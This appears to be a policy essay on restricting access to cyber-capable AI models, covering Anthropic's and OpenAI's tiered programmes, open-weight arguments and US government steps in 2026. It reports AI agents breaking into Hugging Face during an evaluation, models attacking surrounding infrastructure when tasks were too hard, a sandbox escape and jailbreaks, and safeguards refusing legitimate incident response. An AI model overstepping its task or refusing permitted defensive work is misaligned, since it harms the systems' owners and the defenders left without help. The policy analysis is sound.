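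In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic chose organizations where an attack would have serious consequences, and estimated that for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

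Anthropic made general release depend on better safeguards. In May, it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like this, and on 2 June it repeated that such safeguards still had to be developed. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, having judged its new safeguards robust enough. Neither earlier announcement had set a measurable standard for the safeguards, so outsiders could do little to predict the decision or check it against a prior commitment.

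### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 and aims to admit anyone who can show they are a legitimate defender. The company prefers objective criteria and automated identity checks to choosing partners by hand. It does not think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In April it set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this plan with Anthropic's more restrictive rollout.

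OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls this approach "controlled acceleration". The company argues that criminals will use whatever tools they can get, and that limiting the best ones to a few organisations leaves most defenders behind. It also rejects unrestricted release. Users who want a more powerful or more permissive model have to pass stricter checks and accept closer monitoring.

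OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a known flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the ordinary model refused and offered defensive help. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, built the live attack and tested it on a local copy. This version was more useful mainly because OpenAI had trained it to refuse less, more than because it was more skilled.

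OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company reorganised access into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general model, and Daybreak Red provides models trained for security research. On an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login system, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol's training still led it to refuse them. Blue therefore helps with everyday work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, but people who build attacks to test defences need Red.

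### How the two designs converged

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that by June both companies were moving towards selective access. Anthropic now takes applications too, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers that include Mythos models. All three tiers forbid uses such as extortion and mass destruction of data.

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as responding to attacks and confirming flaws. They show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. They must provide evidence such as professional certifications or an accreditation, and confirm that they run background checks. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as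 power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Glasswing's members move to this tier.

| | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's trusted access | Anthropic's verification programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | About 50 organisations, later about 200, chosen by Anthropic | Individuals and organisations that apply | Individuals and organisations that apply; the two higher tiers take only organisations, with up to 75 or 25 users each |
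| What the company checks | Importance of the software, and security | Identity, account security and a legal statement about use | Identity and security, plus proof of professional work for the higher tiers |
| What it monitors | Requests, which it has kept for 30 days since June | Signs of misuse, with possible limits for customers who want no records kept | Stored requests by default, with some exemptions |
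| What ends the restriction | Safeguards strong enough for general release | Better verification and monitoring, which OpenAI expects to broaden access over time | No stated end; Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time |

Anthropic's first design protects the capability better, because a few dozen large organisations are easier to vet and supervise than thousands of applicants. OpenAI's design reaches defenders who might not be invited to a partnership. Which is better depends on how long the gap lasts, because a small partnership has to grow quickly if an equivalent model will be public within months.

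### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic initially withheld the whole of Mythos Preview from general release, including its usefulness for ordinary programming and science. It then split one model into Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted users, which lets it withhold only certain kinds of help and lift one safeguard at a time. For example, it planned a biology programme that would give researchers the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards off and its hacking safeguards on.

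The method also depends on keeping records. Anthropic stores all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, including traffic from business customers, to detect attacks spread across many harmless-looking requests. It says it won't train models on this data. For customers that can't let an outside company hold their records, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned system that would run automated monitoring on data in the customer's own storage.

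OpenAI used a similar split for GPT-6 Astra in September. It released the model to the public with safeguards and gave a group of testers first access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Daybreak Blue users were due to get them next.

This arrangement reduces a drawback that Ee and Kraprayoon attribute to managed access, the public's longer wait for the benefits of a new model. But it also gives attackers more opportunities, because anyone can open a Fable account and try to defeat the safeguards, whereas an outsider could reach Mythos Preview only by stealing it or taking over a partner's account. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so filters and monitoring have to stop the rest.

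Stronger safeguards also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. When a model is sold to everyone, it therefore becomes more important that vetted users can get a less restricted version, because defenders are among the people the safeguards block most often.

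### An orderly sequence of release

Astra's release shows how test results can trigger each step. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability and would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

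OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold. In one test, the model broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. By then, OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards and judged them sufficient for release. Two days later, it released the model to organisations in Daybreak first. Paying customers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

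OpenAI's steps cover one company's model. Adding Glasswing's partnerships, Toner's early warning, and Ee and Kraprayoon's triage gives a fuller sequence, from the first forecast of a capability to its availability in open-weight models.

| Step | Who can use the capability | What triggers the step |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nobody yet | Trials or trends show that the capability is near |
| Hold | The developer's staff, under tighter security | Tests cannot rule out that a model has it |
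| First defenders | Maintainers of widely used software and operators of vital systems | The model's weights are secure, and the partners meet security requirements |
| Vetted applicants | Security professionals, and other organisations through products | Identity checks and monitoring work for large numbers of users |
| General release with safeguards | Everyone, with dangerous uses blocked | Outside testers can't defeat the safeguards cheaply |
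| Open weights | Everyone, without effective safeguards | The slowest important defenders have prepared, or an equivalent is already public |

Anthropic took two of these steps in the opposite order. It released Fable in June but did not open Mythos applications to security professionals in general until October, although they could already apply for looser safeguards on its weaker models. About a month after those applications opened, Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most defenders outside Glasswing had very little time with direct access to Mythos first.

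This suggests that each step needs a deadline as well as a condition, because meeting the condition could easily take longer than the gap lasts. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If a developer expects an open equivalent in six months, and hospitals need three months to test and install fixes, the tools have to reach those hospitals by the third month, even if the developer wants more time to perfect its checks.

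Every step before the last, the release of open weights, is reversible. OpenAI's plan lists ways to tighten access if the danger grows: stricter blocking, lower usage limits, fresh identity checks, a move to a lower tier, or removal. Releasing the weights eliminates these options, so that step needs the strongest evidence, unless another developer has already published an equivalent and the restriction no longer protects anybody.

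The developers themselves judge whether most of these conditions have been met. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing.

### A buffer that nobody uses

Ee and Kraprayoon compare a period of restricted access that defenders waste to China's zero-Covid policy. After its first lockdowns, China eliminated the virus within its borders, and for two years people could travel freely inside the country. But its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA vaccines, and too few vulnerable old people took them. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed. Restricting a model could similarly keep hospitals and utilities from seeing the danger until attackers have an equivalent model.

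Defenders may be worse off than this comparison suggests, because the Chinese government could choose when to end its policy, whereas a leading developer can't choose when the gap ends. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months behind the leading ones.

They reply that triage, translation and distribution should start before the buffer period ends. Some of this is under way. Many small hospitals, school districts and water companies couldn't operate an advanced model themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through security contractors and government programmes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that partners would build the model into security products that such organisations already use, and offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

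These measures provide access and tools but few of the people needed to use them. Ee and Kraprayoon note that training skilled staff could take years, even if hospitals and utilities offered higher pay. Fixing flaws already limits progress at the best-equipped organisations. Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, and Anthropic described verifying and patching them as the new bottleneck. Early access therefore helps least with the power and water systems that worry Hendrycks and colleagues, because these are slow to patch. A few months with a better model may change very little there, and Toner's plans for recovery matter more.

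### Telling defenders from attackers

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix the code, or may have copied it from a company they plan to attack. If the model's developer can't tell which, giving defenders access first could also give it to some attackers.

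Both companies verify who the user is rather than what the user intends. For riskier work, Anthropic also asks for evidence that the organisation does such work and has permission for each test. These checks deter people who want to stay anonymous and give investigators somewhere to start. Account security matters as much, because an attacker can steal a trusted user's login. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

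As a programme grows, vetting becomes less likely to keep out every attacker. Suppose one approved user in 10,000 is malicious or has lost control of their account. A programme with 1,000 users then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such user. With 10,000 users the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is close to certain. The rate is illustrative, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced capabilities. At that scale, a developer has to assume that some attackers will get in, and rely on monitoring and limits on each account to contain the damage.

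Anthropic's August announcement describes another approach, which gives most defenders the model's results without access to the model. In its Claude Security product, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask it to write an attack. This greatly reduces what a dishonest user can do, and it suits organisations that lack the staff to work with a model directly. However, a list of unfixed flaws in widely used open-source code would still be useful to an attacker.

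An honest user can also cause harm if the model exceeds its instructions. During an OpenAI hacking evaluation, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure when a task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to isolate their security work from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to have risky actions reviewed before they run.

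Checks on who gets access can be worthwhile even if some attackers get past them, because most defenders still get a head start over most attackers. This holds only while attackers have no good substitute for the restricted model. Once somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model, attackers can use that without passing any checks, and the checks mainly slow down defenders.

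## The case for wide and early release

Supporters of wide release think most attackers already have good substitutes for a restricted model, so restricting it mainly holds back defenders. They make two proposals that people often confuse. The first is that developers should sell their best closed models to every customer, with hacking abilities intact, and monitor for misuse. The second is that developers should publish the weights of strong models. Developers can monitor use only while they keep the weights to themselves, so an argument that relies on monitoring supports only the first proposal.

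Many security professionals have asked for no more than that. In June 2026, after US export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for all users, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos organised a letter asking the government to lift its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 people signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They complained that the controls had taken "the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it (Defense One, 2026). They also argued that other leading models had the same problem Amazon researchers had reported (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Both Anthropic models were closed, so the request didn't involve publishing any weights.

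### Closed models for every customer

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) supports both proposals but gives separate reasons for each. Saxe was the technical lead for AI security at Meta and has since co-founded a security company.

His case for selling closed models widely begins with the fact that the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker can use a model to find a flaw in a program, but the program's maker can use it to find and fix the flaw before anyone outside the company sees the code. Which side benefits more depends on who adopts the model, how they use it and how fast.

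Saxe expects defenders to gain more than attackers from better models. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the software and networks under attack. They also have more room to improve. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants with traditional techniques, as companies discover when they pay testers to attack them. A better model therefore helps such a team less, and defenders have a strong reason to adopt it quickly because they are currently losing.

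Saxe then considers what attackers would use if they couldn't get the leading closed models. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove the models' refusals and train them further for hacking. The result may be more useful to an attacker than a newer closed model, whose developer has a team watching for abuse. Saxe concludes that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models. If he is right, withholding these models greatly hinders defenders while doing little to stop attackers, so developers should sell them widely and respond quickly to misuse.

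The evidence on what attackers prefer is mixed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that criminals could run GLM-5.2, Z.ai's earlier open-weight model, on their own machines, where no provider could monitor them, and use it to replace tools they had been buying from other criminals, including jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys. This supports Saxe's view that open models suit attackers. But criminals buy jailbreak prompts and stolen keys mostly to use other companies' hosted models, so monitoring had not driven all of them away. Monitoring also works better at some companies than others. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that defeated the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both developers can at least patch these weaknesses.

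Saxe's argument is weakest just after a leading developer makes a large advance. In April 2026, no open model matched Mythos Preview, so withholding it denied attackers capabilities they could not download. The argument grew stronger as other developers caught up. By November, attackers could download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, so withholding a model at that level denied them much less.

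Saxe also points out that AI able to write convincing scam messages has been available for years without transforming crime. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, he said that defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known flaws. He thought releasing Mythos and GPT-5.6 earlier would have done more good than harm.

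In the same interview, Saxe described ransomware gangs as businesses that take up new technology at their own pace, and said that the absence of large damage so far doesn't mean it won't come. He suggested that policymakers plan for three possibilities as if each had a one-in-three chance: nothing changes, attacks get somewhat worse, or attackers suddenly have armies of AI agents. Slow adoption by criminals gives defenders time, but it doesn't show that defenders will still be ahead once the criminals catch up.

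### Publishing the weights

Saxe argues for open weights as a way to avoid dependence on China. If US companies stop publishing strong models, he says, businesses that want to run their own will use Chinese ones. He asks readers to imagine 80% of AI use in liberal democracies running on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls, with those models executing commands on everyone's servers. He accepts that stronger US open-weight models would help attackers work unobserved, but thinks the danger from Chinese-controlled models is much greater.

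Security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, supports part of this. A model trained by an untrusted developer can behave maliciously even when a business runs it on its own machines, so Rescorla wants trusted developers to offer both hosted and open-weight models. But a US model would only need to be about as good as Chinese open-weight models to give businesses an alternative. His argument supports keeping up with the best open-weight models, but not publishing anything more dangerous than what is already public.

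Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter in favour of open weights, has much wider backing. Twenty-five companies signed it at first, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Lichtenberg (2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend even though they sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. At the time, US officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

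Most of the signatories' reasons are economic. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying for the most advanced model every time. Competition lowers prices, and a customer that holds the weights can't be locked in to one supplier.

The signatories also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, so that they can detect and simulate new attacks. Outside researchers can examine published weights, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a breach or hidden fault in one could affect a large part of the economy. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which many people inspect and repair.

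Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that this comparison mostly fails. Many people can read open-source code and correct a mistake in it, but nobody can read a file of weights in the same way, and anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. For safety research, he endorses letting researchers study a model's internals without putting the weights online. He attributes the letter largely to commercial interest, since many signatories sell chips, computing services or applications and would gain if models became cheap.

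Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest on the other side. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control. He disputed their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants developers to settle such questions by testing each capable model before release, whereas the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A developer could wait for evidence of harm before restricting a closed model, but by the time such evidence appeared for an open-weight model, the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

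### Resilience as the main policy

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread and change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The essay was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into making society more resilient. They define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, which includes reducing the chance that a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights, leads to harm, and limiting the damage when it does.

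Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the harm depends on what the user does next. A persuasive email might be an advertisement or the start of a phishing attack. Refusing to write such emails blocks legitimate users, while writing them helps some criminals. They therefore want the main defences to be placed where attacks arrive. For phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings, operating system protections and staff training. Such measures work whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

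Advocates of wide release also consider restriction brittle. If a country's safety depends on keeping a capability secret, one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat the whole policy, and the damage will be worse if nobody has prepared for it. Concentrating AI use in a few models is another weakness because an attack that works on one model would work on every product built with it. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

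In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan applied this argument to hacking in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main precedent is automated tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They became a standard part of software security, and they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

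The precedent is encouraging, but AI models may be more dangerous than fuzzers. A fuzzer usually finds a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out how to turn it into an attack. A Mythos-class model can do both. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they concede that earlier transitions were painful. When the first internet worms appeared, attackers had a large advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites offline.

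They accept some limits on access. Testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure. But they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so they want governments to use those months to prepare defences. To restrict a capability for longer, governments would need to control open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. They expect such controls to keep expanding as new technologies appear. They would want a strong justification for any policy that acts on predicted harm, restricts people who haven't caused harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

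Advocates of wide release cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption as an example of the harm such controls can do. The government limited exports, proposed that companies build in secret access for the authorities, and investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

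Kapoor and Narayanan's plan includes AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry. Its main weakness is that governments have done little of this so far. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. Their argument shows that resilience would be worth more than a short delay if governments paid for it, but it is a much weaker case for releasing a model before hospitals and others get that help.

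Narayanan and Kapoor are also more cautious about open weights than the letter's signatories. They list open releases among measures that would increase resilience if AI develops as they expect but could make a superintelligent system harder to control if they are wrong. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

### How Hugging Face used an open-weight model

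Supporters of open weights often cite the response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the company did before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped detect the intrusion. The security team then wanted AI agents to use a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker to reconstruct the sequence, identify the affected passwords and keys, and separate real damage from decoys.

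The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include large amounts of real attack code. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the decision to use a Chinese model drew more attention than the attack.

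The case shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model can be good enough for some important work even when it is less capable than the leading models. Vetted access could have prevented the refusals if the company had arranged it beforehand, but it still wouldn't have let the company keep all the data on its own servers. Being able to do that is a more lasting advantage of open weights. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

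One success can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face also had its own computing infrastructure and AI expertise, which a small hospital would lack. And the team used GLM-5.2 to interpret an attack that had already happened, so the case provides little evidence about the value of publishing models that are better at breaking in.

The attack counts against the assumption that keeping weights closed is enough. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that it came from a leading developer's own closed models, running with reduced safeguards, and that the developer took around ten days to identify the problem. The attacker had fewer restrictions than the people trying to investigate the attack.

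### Defenders who can't move quickly

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics faster than a hospital can change its defences. Saxe partly agrees, noting that large banks may have hundreds of security staff, but a regional hospital network, the kind of victim criminals often choose, sometimes has one IT worker and a colleague who has picked up some security. Rescorla agrees with supporters of wide release that stopping misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, but thinks AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time.

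One reply is that delaying release makes the hospital's position worse. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait for the best tools. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that restrictions at best delay determined attackers and at worst leave defenders behind. Jaya Baloo, the security chief of the company Aisle, says in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limited access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. But being allowed to buy a model does little for a hospital that has no one to operate it.

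A better reply is that other people can do much of the work for the hospital. Saxe describes a Google team that used AI to find and fix thousands of flaws, he thinks in the Chrome browser, apparently before attackers could exploit them. A hospital that installs the updates benefits without using the model. This works for software that gets regular updates, which Hendrycks and colleagues exempt from their case for restriction, but not for a medical device or industrial controller that nobody can patch. Wide release helps attackers find flaws in such equipment, and its owners can only isolate it, replace it or prepare to work without it.

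### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

The signatories of the July letter acknowledge that a mistaken release of open weights is hard to reverse. Testing a model longer before publishing it can reduce the risk. In August, Z.ai, a company committed to open weights, said it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and use the time to test and strengthen its controls, Axios reported. Two weeks is very little time for defenders, though, and simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards in most of the tests by Anthropic's researchers.

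Supporters of open weights can also reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. A follower that publishes a model no better than those already available adds almost none. This is a good defence of many open releases, but not of a leading developer's. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have gained an ability they couldn't get elsewhere, before Glasswing's partners had searched their own code. Small additions also accumulate. If six developers in turn each publish a slightly better hacking model, each can truthfully say it added little, but together they have given attackers a much stronger tool.

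Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to stay ready to change course therefore applies only to models whose weights nobody has published. A developer could reduce the risk by selling a closed model first and studying how customers misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. But if Saxe is right that serious attackers avoid monitored models, the developer would learn little about what those attackers would do with an unmonitored copy.

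## The case for putting the decision in public hands

No US law required Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. As Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, it would probably have been legal for a company to release a similar model to everyone without warning. People who want the decision in public hands may disagree about how long to restrict a capability, but they object to a company making that choice for everybody else.

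### Why a company should not decide alone

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* praises Anthropic's restraint but notes that it was voluntary and that little would make the next developer act the same way. The advocacy group also doubts that developers' written safety policies are enough. It cites GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "high" risk for hacking under its own policy, then allegedly released without some of the safeguards that critics thought the rating required. Developers write and apply these policies themselves and profit from releases, so they have an obvious reason to interpret the policies leniently.

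A second argument is that a company can control its own models, but a capability also spreads through published research, distillation and other developers' open-weight releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that no developer, however responsible, can manage that spread alone. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* applies the same reasoning to safeguards, which work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous ability has them, including Chinese open-weight models. Achieving that would require domestic regulation and international negotiation.

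The two arguments require different remedies. A US agency with power over releases could stop a careless American company, which would address the first. Addressing the second would also require some kind of international agreement, because the agency could not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China.

Some developers accept that they shouldn't decide alone. After Trump's executive order on AI in June, an OpenAI executive told Politico that no lab should be making such decisions "unilaterally". But large developers may also welcome a public process out of self-interest. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that they can use one to borrow the government's legitimacy and keep smaller competitors out, especially if they help write the rules.

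### Tests, evidence and people who can judge them

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants independent testers to examine a dangerous model before its release and the developer to write a safety case, a document long used in industries such as aviation and energy. In it, the developer makes a specific claim, such as that ordinary users can't get working cyberattacks out of the model, and sets out the evidence, assumptions and remaining doubts. Outside evaluators then check the argument. This puts the burden on the developer to show that a release is acceptably safe, which publishing test results doesn't do.

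A safety case for an open-weight model would be much harder to make, because the developer would have to show that the model is acceptable without any safeguards. The group also concedes that safety cases do not address research findings that spread outside any one developer's release process.

Someone in government has to be able to judge all this. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) propose expanding the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. They consider it the US government's deepest source of AI expertise. They also want CAISI to develop tests for open-weight models now, assuming that users will remove the safeguards. If no such tests exist when a powerful open-weight model alarms officials, national security agencies could easily persuade political leaders that a ban is the only option.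 In July 2026, Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged that neither the government nor outside evaluators were ready to test models at scale.

They also worry that a badly run process will make developers secretive. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its next model might keep quiet if no law requires it to report the danger and doing so could lead to an unpredictable crackdown. The government would then lose the early part of the adaptation buffer, when it could have been preparing defences.

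### Building capacity before writing rules

*Radical Optionality* appeared two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now while building a government that could regulate well if it had to. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and there is a real possibility of this within ten years.
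- Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks such systems would bring.
- Governments will inevitably oversee a technology with such large military uses to some degree.
- Competent institutions take years to build.

If all four hold, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably regulate late and badly, and may damage the industry without protecting the public. The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on preparation. They think even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost, but they are much more careful about harming innovation.

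Most of their measures give the government information or people. Developers would report sensitive matters, such as the results of safety tests, confidentially to a federal agency and publish the rest. An abandoned rule from the Biden administration would have done part of this, and Winter and Bullock estimate that complying would have taken one email every few months from each of about five companies. Auditors would later check that each developer had an adequate safety plan and followed it. The law would protect employees who reported a serious danger even if their employer had done nothing illegal. Governments would also set security standards for model weights, pay for more testing and keep a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency.

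Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the rules cover, because legislatures are slow to change a definition. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Falling training costs undermine cost thresholds as well as compute thresholds.

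They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. For instance, a legislature could require outside review of any model that passes a set test of hacking ability, and pass that law before such a model exists. With a gap of only a few months, this would work far better than starting to write the law after the first demonstration.

One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that collecting reports and hiring testers gives an agency little power to coerce. Their reply is fair for reporting and testing, but less so for flexible definitions, which let an agency extend its own authority. Winter and Bullock accept that such definitions reduce democratic control somewhat, and rely on elected officials to supervise the agency.

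Winter and Bullock take the risk of political abuse more seriously. They left emergency powers out of their proposal, even though such powers could stop a dangerous release quickly, because a government could also use them against its opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be punishing a US company for its position in a contract negotiation.

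Their proposal leaves open who should control a release while the government is still preparing. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months. If that is right and competent institutions take years to build, those started after a capability appears will be too late for that capability and ready only for later ones. The US government faced its first such decision less than two months after the essay appeared.

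### What the United States did in June 2026

The Trump administration took four steps in under four weeks, each on a different legal footing.

| Date | Step | Legal power | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order setting up voluntary review before release | The president's general authority; no specific law cited | Not mentioned, though a developer could volunteer one |
| 5 June | National security memorandum on the government's own use of AI | The president's direction of agencies and their contracts | Contract pressure reaches only developers that want government business |
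| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Not covered; both models were closed |
| 26 June | Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | Not covered; the model was closed |

Trump had planned to sign the executive order in May. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Critics of the draft feared that it would slow US companies and that voluntary review could turn into mandatory licensing. The final version cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30.

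*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order, gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer a covered model for up to 30 days of government access before giving it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to design this framework. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and patching of software flaws, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

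The 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, and they may get it well before the public does. Just Security notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partner stage can last, so a willing developer and the government could restrict a model to partners indefinitely. If defenders have only four to seven months before an open-weight equivalent appears, a full month of government access uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that time. Less of that time is lost if the developer would have spent the month testing anyway.

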